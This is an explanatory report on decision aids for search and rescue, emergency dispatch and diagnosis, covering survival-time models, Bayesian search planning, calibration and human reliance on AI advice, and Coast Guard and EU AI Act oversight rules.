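The six deaths are a better test of the model than the four survivals, because nobody knows how much longer the survivors would have lived. The model overestimated survival time for five of the people who died and underestimated it by about an hour for the other. Its developers call this conservative, since the errors would mostly make a search longer. That bias is sensible when setting a limit on searching, but it makes the model a poor guide to when a particular person will die. Ten people are also far too few to show whether its probabilities are calibrated, and the developers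 describe the model as "to a degree, untested".

The experts disagreed on the body temperature that counts as death. Turner's team wanted 25°C, while some physiologists preferred 28°C or 30°C because a person in the sea has to stay alert enough to keep their mouth above water. Lowering the threshold from 28°C to 25°C lengthened the predictions by 3.5 to more than 14 hours. With a 25°C threshold, a person in 26°C water can never get cold enough to die in the model, so the program needs an arbitrary cut-off. This was 80 hours in the 2008 version, and Turner and colleagues recommended 120.

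They also proposed a simpler guide to the longest time anyone could be expected to survive in the water. From 501 recorded survivals they selected 12 of the most extreme, fitted a curve and added a safety margin:

maximum hours = 5.75 × e^(0.1 × water temperature in °C)

This gives limits of 21 hours at 13°C, 28 hours at 16°C and 70 hours at 25°C. But people enter the record as survivors only if somebody finds them. If coastguards stop searching at the limit, few people will be found alive after it, and the record will seem to confirm the limit.

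### People who outlived the limit

Rob Hewitt, a New Zealand diver, survived for 75 hours in 16°C water, more than two and a half times the limit on that curve. He was a heavily built man in a full wetsuit with a hood and gloves. PSDA, which takes build and clothing into account, gave him 81 hours, although its developers made that calculation after they knew the outcome. Their model was too pessimistic about another man in the Guaymas accident, who swam for 35 hours to get help when it predicted that he would last 32. (They left him out of the ten because he was swimming.)

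Others have been found after searchers gave up. In October 2023, two men failed to return to Grays Harbor, Washington, in a 43-foot boat called the *Evening*. The Coast Guard suspended its search on a Wednesday. The next day, it announced that a passing boater had since found one of them on a raft 70 miles north-west of Cape Flattery, according to CBS News' *Sailor missing at sea for 2 weeks found alive in life raft*. The Chronicle's *One of two mariners rescued after boat went missing off Washington coast* reports that the only clue to the boat's position had been a phone signal from just outside Westport, near the harbour it had left.

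The crews had searched more than 14,000 square miles in a little over eight hours, but the area searched is a poor guide to whether they would have seen him. To cover that much water in eight hours at 150 miles an hour, a single aircraft would have had to space its lines nearly 12 miles apart, and four aircraft about three miles apart. If the sweep width for a raft was two miles, which is a guess, the probability of detection was about 16% with one aircraft and 50% with four.

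Xu and colleagues say that controllers have sometimes suspended searches for people who were still alive and were later rescued. Soundings, a boating magazine, therefore goes too far in telling families that the Coast Guard is "never giving up early" when it suspends a search. These rescues don't prove that suspending the searches was unreasonable. If 750 searches were suspended each year, and each left a 1% chance that the person was alive, seven or eight people a year would still be alive when the searching stopped.

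### When the person is somewhere else

After a day of looking for a 25-year-old boater off St. Augustine Beach, Florida, a Coast Guard officer had "high confidence that if he was out there, we would have found him". Searchers then found him alive, according to WSVN's *Boater who went missing off St. Augustine Beach found alive*. When searchers are confident they would have found someone but haven't, they have reason to doubt the search area as well as the person's survival.

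Suppose there is a 10% chance that the missing person is outside the search area, and crews search the area with a cumulative probability of detection of 90%. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person is outside as

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 53%

As in the MH370 example, the failure is evidence against the original assumptions, and the planner should now think they were slightly more likely wrong than right.

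A tool that omits this share will tend to treat a failed search as evidence of death. In another invented example, a man on a raft may be alive in the search area, may have sunk there, or may be alive elsewhere. Each search has a 90% chance of finding him if he is afloat in the area and no chance otherwise.

| | At the start | After one failed search | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in the search area | 60% | 13% | 1% |
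| Sunk in the search area | 30% | 65% | 74% |
| Alive somewhere else | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| Total chance he is alive | 70% | 35% | 26% |
| Same chance if the tool omits "somewhere else" | 67% | 17% | 2% |

After two searches, the incomplete tool gives a 2% chance that the missing person is alive, and most planners would stop searching. The fuller calculation gives 26%, nearly all of it from the chance that he is alive somewhere nobody has looked.

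Even when the target is probably outside the search area, planners may not know where to send an aircraft. In the simpler example, with a 53% chance that the target is outside, suppose the outside area is ten times as large as the original one. Repeating the search inside would have a 43% chance of success, while the same effort spent on a tenth of the outside area would have about 5%. The two chances would be about equal only after a second failed search inside. Before then, the best response to a high probability outside is to question the assumptions. Staff can do this without using any fuel, by phoning harbours, asking the family again about the route and checking who reported the last position.

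Land searchers call this share "Rest of the World", or ROW, which Wharton (2000) lists in *Search and Rescue Management* as a pseudo-region covering everywhere outside the search area. In Wharton's preliminary simulations of searches for lost people in New Zealand, plans that let teams search beyond the initial priority area generally did better than plans that did not.

### Suspending a case without closing it

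Under Coast Guard rules, a coordinator may suspend a search when further effort appears futile. A checklist covers whether crews looked in the right place for the right object, whether the initial position was certain, and whether the person could have survived both the accident and the time since. Suspension ends active searching but leaves the case open, and crews can resume if new evidence suggests that the person was outside the area they searched or that earlier information was wrong. After the rescue from the *Evening*, WRTV reported that the Coast Guard was waiting for the survivor's account before deciding what to do about the other man.

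The criteria leave much to judgement. Turner and colleagues interviewed command-centre staff and found that planners might stop when they subjectively judged the next sortie's chance of success to be a few percent, or even below 1%. Planners took debris in the search area as a sign that they were looking in the right place, and lifejackets missing from the boat as a sign that its crew might still be afloat.

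Planners also routinely multiplied the predicted survival time by 1.5 or 2, and then often searched until the next sunset. They did not trust their model, an older Canadian one that could not predict survival beyond 36 hours and was of little use in warm water. Some margin was reasonable, but planners overrode the model in almost every case, without any information about the person that the model lacked. It would be better to build the uncertainty into the model once. Turner and colleagues proposed to count their new tool a success if planners stopped adding these margins.

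The Coast Guard office that commissioned the tool did not want percentages on the survival graph, so the proposed scale ran from "Good" to "Unlikely/Deceased". A planner can't multiply "Poor" by a 3% chance of detection, and nobody can test whether "Poor" is calibrated. The proposed screen did at least give the times when the chance of survival would fall below 50% and 10%.

Two Pacific cases from April 2026 show why searches shouldn't all stop after a fixed number of days. MarineLink (2026) reports that a Coast Guard crew found three members of a family alive and uninjured in a 23-foot skiff after seven days, when the search area had grown to more than 14,000 square nautical miles. Later that month, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) suspended its search for a fisherman who had reportedly fallen overboard four days earlier, more than 1,200 miles off Hawaii. Both might have been hard to find, but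 the family had a boat to keep them out of the water, so their chance of being alive would have fallen much more slowly than the fisherman's.

### Searching on against the numbers

Coast Guard staff told Turner and colleagues that they usually kept searching until media attention had faded, and added a day if the family got a prominent politician involved. British and French planners described similar pressure. The American staff said the extra searching did not find people. They gave no count, but the claim is plausible because extra days come at the end of a search, when the person is usually least likely to be alive and crews are least likely to find them. The practice is also unfair because the length of a search depends partly on whom the family knows.

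A very small chance of saving someone can still justify another search flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the flight has a 0.2% chance of saving one person, or 0.002 lives on average.

| What the sortie puts at risk | Average lives lost |
|---|---|
| Crew of four in good weather, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash | 0.0004 |
| The same crew in a storm, with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 0.004 |
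| A 5% chance of another emergency, where the delay cuts one person's chance of survival by 10 points | 0.005 |

The sortie saves more lives than it risks in good weather with a second helicopter on standby, but it risks more lives than it saves in a storm or when it uses the district's only helicopter. The decision threshold therefore changes from night to night, and a coastguard that always stopped at 1% would sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. In Soundings' *The Coast Guard is constantly refining its crucial drift calculations*, Arthur Allen and Chris Turner, who worked on the Coast Guard's drift and survival research, describe the hardest form of this choice, in which controllers may have to move aircraft from people who are probably dead to others who may still be alive.

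As with any override, the best reason to continue a search is information that the decision aid lacks. If a survival suit is missing from the boat, or a witness saw a raft inflate, searchers need to recalculate the survival time. A relative who asks for one more day may only be hoping, but may also know that the missing man always fished off a reef to the south.

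## What helps operators use calibrated advice well?

An operator who has information the aid lacks has to combine it with the aid's probability. Calibration alone does not guarantee that any sensible way of combining the two will work well.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that, in yes-or-no decisions, a perfectly calibrated aid can still leave every sensible person making worse decisions than the available information allows. The proof assumes that a sensible person never becomes less willing to act when either the aid's probability or their own confidence rises.

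This invented example follows the pattern in their proof. On each of 600 calls, a dispatcher forms a low, medium or high suspicion of cardiac arrest before looking at the aid's figure. Each percentage in the table is the share of actual arrests among the 100 calls in that cell.

| Aid's figure | Low suspicion | Medium suspicion | High suspicion | All calls with this figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
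| 30% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 40% | No calls | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 70% | No calls | No calls | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows that the aid is calibrated. The dispatcher's suspicion is also informative, since arrests make up 10% of the low-suspicion calls, 40% of the medium and 50% of the high. But when suspicion is high and the aid's figure is 40%, only 10% of calls are arrests. This could happen if a panicking caller raised both the dispatcher's suspicion and the aid's figure, even though panic was poor evidence of an arrest.

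If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the decision threshold is 50%, and the best policy is to act in the three cells marked 70%. That gives the right decision on 480 calls. But the dispatcher would have to act on a highly suspicious call when the aid shows 30% and stand down on an equally suspicious one when it shows 40%. A dispatcher who won't reverse decisions this way can be right on at most 400 calls, the same number as the aid alone.

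The problem disappears if the chance of an arrest never falls when either the aid's figure or the dispatcher's suspicion rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property alignment. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the aid separately at each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the aid would then show 10% or 70% in each cell, and a dispatcher who acted on anything above 50% would be right 480 times. This method needs more data, because three levels of suspicion and ten bands of probability make 30 groups to calibrate. The software also needs the dispatcher's level of suspicion before it shows a number.

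The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. In data from 471 online participants doing four tasks, people who saw an AI's confidence outperformed the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment. Four tasks are too few to prove much, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later varied alignment on purpose in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and a calibrated probability from an AI. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the best guess.

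Those groups also saw differently biased selections of cards, which may explain some of the gap. A cleaner comparison changed only the AI's figures. Recalibrating them to the confidence of players in the worst-aligned group improved final guesses by about 2 points. Alignment is a good explanation of why calibrated numbers can help less than expected, but adjusting the numbers to improve alignment has so far had little effect.

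### Numeric confidence, honest or overstated

When an aid gives its estimate as a number, the operator can compare it with a decision threshold and rely on the aid more in cases where it is more likely to be right. Both uses depend on the number being well calibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

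Advice with calibrated confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 points when confidence was overstated and 6.5 when it was understated. People who saw the overstated figures accepted wrong advice more often (41% against 28%), and only 11 of the 42 realised that the figures were too high. This is unsurprising, because even someone keeping an exact count would need more than 60 outcomes to distinguish a gap between 80% and 70% from chance. Every group saw confidence figures, so the experiment did not test whether showing calibrated figures is better than showing none.

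An earlier experiment found, by contrast, that overstating confidence can help. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first used thousands of people's answers to model how they respond to advice. About half the time, people did not change their response. The researchers then calculated which distortion of the stated confidence would lead to the best final answers. It moved the figures well away from 50%, so that even low-confidence advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

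New participants used the distorted confidence figures to help them date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat of the painting and city tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with overstated confidence figures than with undistorted ones.

The advice in that repeat was right 89% of the time, while earlier participants working alone were right on 64% of the paintings and 71% of the cities. When advice is that much more accurate than a person's own judgment, almost anything that makes people follow it will help. In the researchers' simulations, overstatement added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Li's AI was right 70% of the time, so the two experiments may not conflict.

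Vodrahalli and colleagues accept the objection that overstatement misleads the operator, and describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". Overstatement also has practical problems. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that a boat is in the north, and always moves halfway towards the aid's figure. If the right answer is the aid's 70%, displaying 70% moves the planner only to 60%, while displaying 90% moves the planner to 70%, as intended. But a colleague who trusts the aid completely ends up at 90%, and may send a crew into a storm as a result. Once the first planner notices the exaggeration and moves only a quarter of the way, displaying 90% leads to 60%, and the planner will now discount an honest 90% too.

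Participants in the 2022 experiments had little chance to notice that the AI overstated its confidence, because nobody told them which answers were right. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people which answers were right and whether the AI was overconfident. This time 31 of 42 recognised the overstatement. They accepted wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Their results were no better overall.

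Dispatchers use the same aid for years and learn how many calls turned out to be real, so they are likely to notice if its numbers are exaggerated. Calibrating to the user's confidence is a more durable response to the same problem because it adapts the number to the person while keeping it accurate.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the operator something to check. If a model's explanation for a cancer diagnosis is a mass in the left lung, and the radiologist sees no mass there, the radiologist has a reason to reject the diagnosis. But a plausible explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

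In the largest recent test with specialists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4.

| Output the radiologists saw | How often the model's diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
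|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues credit the model's step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists find its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Help with finding errors may explain part of that gain, but the diagnoses that came with the reasoning were also 5 points more accurate. To separate the two effects, a study would have to give radiologists the same diagnoses with and without the reasoning.

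A rise in accuracy can also hide a rise in over-reliance. In a hypothetical 100 cases where a doctor and an aid disagree, the aid is right in 70 and the doctor in 30. If the doctor accepts the aid's answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, the final answer is right in 54 cases. If a fluent explanation raises that rate to 80%, the final answer is right in 62 cases, but the doctor now accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 18. The doctor defers more often but is no better at telling good advice from bad. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

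### Judging before seeing the advice

Making operators record their own judgement before they see the aid's number should protect them from anchoring on it. It also preserves any private information behind that judgement, and gives the software the operator's confidence level, which it needs for alignment.

The best recent trial does not show a clear benefit from having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first. In both groups the AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point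 difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would affect a patient.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so anchoring on it was usually a good idea in this trial. Judging first can help more when the aid is often wrong or the operator often has information the aid lacks. The doctors who judged first were still willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

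The trial also showed an unexpected drawback of having doctors go first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could read their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation is counting one opinion twice. Software can avoid this by producing its answer before it receives the operator's.

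In search planning, the scenario weights already reflect the planner's opinion, so an independent check requires a second planner to set weights without seeing the first planner's. On an emergency call, there may be no time for dispatchers to form their own judgment before seeing the advice. Doctors who judged first took about a minute longer per case. That difference could be due to chance, but a minute is more than half the time Copenhagen's dispatchers took to recognise a cardiac arrest.

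### A list with a guaranteed hit rate

An aid can give the operator a short list of possible answers instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model was not trained on. For each patient, staff look up the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, then rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15% for each new patient. If a new patient comes from the same population as the others, the probability for their correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, so the list has a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis. This holds even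 if the model's percentages are badly calibrated.

In four cancer-classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when the model's top answer was wrong, its list of possible answers contained the right one 79.7% of the time. A list of every possible disease would always contain the right one, so lists should be judged by whether people decide better with them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in an early randomised trial that people were more accurate with lists that grew when the model was uncertain than with lists of a fixed length. That could help explain why the radiologists who were given five diagnoses for every patient gained so little.

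Specialists seem to benefit too. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either one suggested reading of a heart tracing or a set of possible readings. The sets improved accuracy, mostly in complex cases and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. In complex cases, the difference was about half a standard deviation. The study used staged advice, so it tested the format and not a working system.

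Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the 90% is an average over patients. Some medical papers have wrongly presented it as a guarantee for the individual. If lists contain the right answer for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and four-fifths of cases are easy, the overall rate is 90%, but a doctor with a hard case has a 30% chance of getting a list without the right answer.

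The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past patients that a hospital might have. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on too few past patients. The 90% guarantee holds even with only nine past patients, but about one hospital in seven would then have a true rate below 80% (0.8^9 ≈ 0.13). With 999 patients, nearly all hospitals would be within two points of 90%.

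For life-or-death decisions, the list's omissions matter more. It does not show how likely each diagnosis is, so the doctor cannot compare any of them with a decision threshold. It may also omit a fatal condition with a 5% probability, even though the threshold for testing for that condition is 2%. Some lists instead include too much. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with sets of labels from several experts and found that the lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Where calibrated probabilities exist, showing them beside the list would address both problems.

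A stricter version only lets the operator choose from the list. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people playing a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. At each step, an AI greyed out the burning squares it rated poorly, and the player picked from the rest. With the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than players without help and just over 2% higher than the AI on its own. This is notable because people and AI together rarely beat the better of the two. But the system works by preventing overrides, so a planner who had just heard from the fisherman's brother could not send the helicopter south if the software had greyed out that area.

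### Handing over the hard cases

An aid can also leave cases to a person when it is unsure. This improves accuracy only if the person is better than the aid at those cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the aid is right on 98% of the 80 easy ones and 60% of the 20 hard ones, for a total of 90.4 correct. If doctors take over the hard cases and are right on 75% of them, the total rises to 93.4. If doctors find the same cases hard and are right on only 55%, it falls to 89.4. The Copenhagen software seemed to miss many of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, so an emergency service should check for this overlap before relying on dispatchers to handle the cases the aid leaves to them.

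The closest evidence to a field test comes from breast screening. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8% detected by standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms and less reading for the radiologists. This arrangement suits screening because there is time for a second reader, which there isn't when someone calls about a dying relative.

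The hospital also needs evidence that the cases the aid keeps are safe. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a system that tests whether the data support a claimed limit on severe errors. The system could certify a limit of 5% for collections of COVID-19 and skin images, though not for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. It could not certify 1% for any of the three collections it examined, and could not have done so even if there had been no errors, because so low a limit requires many cases. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs 59 severe cases in a row without an error. For 1% it needs 299, and more if it wants to make the same claim for several groups of patients.

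### Practice with rapid feedback

Weather forecasters are the usual model for training people to handle probabilities. They give a probability of rain every day, learn the next day whether it rained, and can score themselves over hundreds of forecasts. Operators could use the same kind of practice to learn how much to trust an aid at each level of their own confidence.

Alignment should make this easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studied how quickly a learner can find the best policy from repeated decisions. Without alignment, a dispatcher with four levels of suspicion and an aid with ten possible figures may have to learn separately what to do in each of 40 combinations. Alignment reduces this to four cut-offs, one for each level of suspicion. On data from two experiments with people, a learner that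 assumed alignment did better even when alignment held only roughly. However, the learners were algorithms, and nobody has shown that dispatchers would learn as efficiently.

The mathematics also assumes that the learner finds out what the right decision was, whichever decision they made. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics before the laboratory result comes back will get the result either way, but a child-protection worker who decides not to investigate may never find out whether that was the right decision.

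Recorded calls with known outcomes would give dispatchers faster practice. If arrests are 1% of real calls, a practice set that is half arrests would save time, but it could teach dispatchers to expect far too many, much as people who used the dengue-heavy AI began to diagnose dengue before seeing its advice. Trainers could keep the share of arrests realistic, or tell dispatchers the true rate and score their probabilities against it. Li's second experiment suggests scoring the aid's answers separately from its confidence, so that people who discover its confidence is inflated don't also reject advice that is usually right.

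### From volunteers to tired professionals

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from novices, such as online volunteers, who differ from working operators in important ways. They often know less than the AI, so anything that makes them follow its advice looks like an improvement. They also have few habits to unlearn and lose only a few pence if they are wrong.

The studies with experts suggest that the people who already know the most gain less. The less experienced cardiologists benefited more from sets. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of 21 dental professionals and students looking for early tooth decay on X-rays, found no significant change in accuracy among the more experienced groups. AI support moved participants' judgements towards the AI's and made participants more confident, even in wrong decisions. With so few participants, the study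 could have missed a modest benefit.

Time pressure probably weakens any remedy that requires the operator's attention during the decision. The step-by-step explanations that helped radiologists averaged 189 words, or about 45 seconds of reading, and the doctors in the GPT-4 trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. Under time pressure, the pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested relied on the AI more, and when they abandoned a right answer to follow it, their new answers were further from the truth. None of these experiments tested exhausted staff at the end of a night shift.

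The mathematical results don't depend on who the operator is. Misaligned figures limit experts as well as volunteers, and a list designed to include the right answer 90% of the time has the same hit rate at any hour, provided the patients resemble those used to set it. But people's responses to the advice vary. A service choosing among the remedies should therefore start with work it can finish before a shift: calibrating the aid on its own cases, checking which cases both the aid and its staff get wrong, and practising on recorded cases. It should test explanations, lists and asking operators to judge a case before they see the advice. These tests should involve its own staff working at their normal pace and include some wrong advice, because an experiment in which the aid is nearly always right can't show whether anyone would catch its errors.

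## Who is responsible for the decision, and what do the rules require?

A planner who overrides the map and sends the helicopter south may have to explain that choice if the fisherman was in the north. Coastguard doctrine and European law both leave the decision with a person like this planner, but they give much less guidance on when to overrule the software. Some employers settle that question themselves through targets and discipline.

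### What the Coast Guard asks of its planners

The U.S. Coast Guard (2009) made SAROPS "the primary search planning tool" in the Addendum, its main search-and-rescue manual. Staff had to plan searches with SAROPS or an approved manual method, and open a SAROPS case as soon as possible. In the same edition, the Coast Guard said it did not want to place "undue restrictions on use of sound judgement". These instructions are compatible because a coordinator can be required to produce a plan and still be free to reject it.

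The 2009 edition did warn planners not to discount one kind of SAROPS plan without examining it carefully. When someone is in water where the current changes sharply from place to place, the area they could have drifted to grows very quickly, and SAROPS may recommend search lines more than 0.1 nautical miles apart. That looks wrong to anyone who has learned to search for swimmers along closely spaced lines.

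It also required the coordinator to consider adding aircraft, vessels or time if other information supported a distress alert and the software put the plan's probability of success below 75%. Calibration can therefore affect the decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the boat is in the area the plan covers. If the planner enters a probability of detection of 0.9, the software shows an 81% probability of success, so the rule doesn't prompt the coordinator to consider adding resources. If the real probability of detection is 0.6, the probability of success is only 54%, which is below the threshold.

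The manual disclaimed any duty to the public and allowed the Coast Guard to depart from it without notice. Courts can still hold the Coast Guard responsible for its staff's decisions. In 2001 a federal judge found it liable for deaths on the sailboat *Morning Dew* because staff in Charleston had not launched a search.

### More authority for coordinators

In February 2026 the Coast Guard issued an interim revision of the Addendum that gives operational commanders and search mission coordinators more authority. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), the notice announcing the revision to all units, describes the main change as one to how staff classify cases. Search services sort emergencies into uncertainty, alert and distress phases. Under the old policy, some kinds of call or signal automatically counted as distress. Staff must now evaluate each one promptly and choose the phase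 based on all the circumstances.

Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, describes this change as part of the Coast Guard's biggest overhaul of search policy in over three decades, and as a move from reactive procedures to deliberate risk management by commanders. In the terms used earlier for alerts, headquarters had set a very low decision threshold, and each coordinator is now asked to judge both the evidence and the threshold.

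Whether that saves lives depends on which alerts coordinators downgrade. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 alerts arrive by a route that used to count as distress, and 50 are real emergencies. If coordinators downgrade 600 of the false alarms but also 10 of the real emergencies, they avoid 60 needless launches for each emergency they delay. The change is worth making only if delaying one emergency does less than 60 times as much harm as one needless launch.

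The Channel disaster provides evidence for both sides. A coordinator who believes callers exaggerate could now act on that belief at the first step, but HM Coastguard's practice of classifying every small boat as "distress" had not helped.

The Coast Guard is also changing its training, but more slowly. It has created a qualification called SAR Mission Manager for people who plan and manage searches. Staff who already held certain watch qualifications received it automatically and must complete the new requirements by the time they transfer or by February 2029, whichever comes first. Some coordinators' staff will therefore work under the new policy for years before finishing the training designed to support it.

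Planners and coordinators also practise on SAROPS every quarter. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025), one of the three required exercises must be a scenario that headquarters issues nationwide. Comparing responses to this scenario could show how differently planners weight the same evidence. Real cases don't allow that comparison because no two coordinators get the same one.

In February the Coast Guard expected to finish the wider revision in July 2026. By late May, Shapiro was promising the updated Addendum only "later this year", and it is unclear whether the Coast Guard has finished it since.

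The February notice lists the officials who can suspend an active search separately from the search mission coordinators who run it. The district commander normally holds the power to suspend a search and can delegate it to the commander of a sector, the local level of command. Unless the same officer holds both roles, a coordinator who thinks further searching is futile therefore needs approval from a second person, a check that was missing in the search for "Charlie" in the Channel.

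### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely.

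The article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, particularly when it gives recommendations to a human decision-maker. Awareness is a weak protection, judging by the pilots who shut down an engine on a false warning despite a reminder before the flight. The article has no matching clause on under-reliance. A provider could follow it closely and produce dispatchers who are wary of trusting the software too much, when the service's actual problem is that they ignore it.

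Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions, but the article doesn't mention calibration. A provider could therefore report an excellent AUC for software whose 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time, like the "overstating" aid on the invented ward.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This year's amendments kept this duty but weakened a more general one. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the law no longer requires any particular result. An emergency service that uses a high-risk aid must still meet the stricter duty in Article 26.

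### Would a search planner count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting priorities for dispatch, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, which closely matches the Copenhagen tool. Software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not in the high-risk category.

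A search planner such as SAROPS is a harder case. It can be high-risk only if it is an "AI system" as the Act defines one, which datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes as a threshold requirement. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have counted it as one, because the proposal's list of AI techniques included "Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods", but legislators dropped the list. The final definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions or recommendations, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

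There is a reasonable argument that a conventional drift planner belongs among the exclusions, because people wrote its equations for wind and current, measured how rafts drift and chose the rule for updating the map. The argument against excluding it is that the software works out the map and the search plan from the details of the case. The case for exclusion would be much weaker if the planner had learned from data how objects drift or how well crews see them.

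If the planner is an AI system, the next question is whether its use is on the list. The Commission's draft suggests that emergency services may include search and rescue organisations, although each country decides which bodies count. Forecasting software is covered only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch those services. Under the draft, a model of how a wildfire might spread is not covered, but a system that clearly recommends where to send firefighters is, even though staff make the final decision. By that test, the part of SAROPS that assigns each aircraft a rectangle to search is probably covered, though a drift forecast alone probably is not.

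The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The Commission's examples include software that interprets weather risks before a probable fire or flood so that commanders can position crews, and a display of where the casualties are at an emergency site. A coastguard could argue that a probability map is also preparatory. But the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and recommending a flight plan during a live search goes well beyond preparation. A planner that does this would probably be high-risk, provided that it is an AI system.

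None of this is settled, because the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The Act would still apply to software bought from an American company, because it covers providers anywhere in the world that put systems into service in the EU. It excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, but a navy that uses its planner to search for missing fishermen could hardly claim that exclusion.

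### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Type of system | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency-call, dispatch and triage aids listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
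| AI covered through EU product-safety law, including some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

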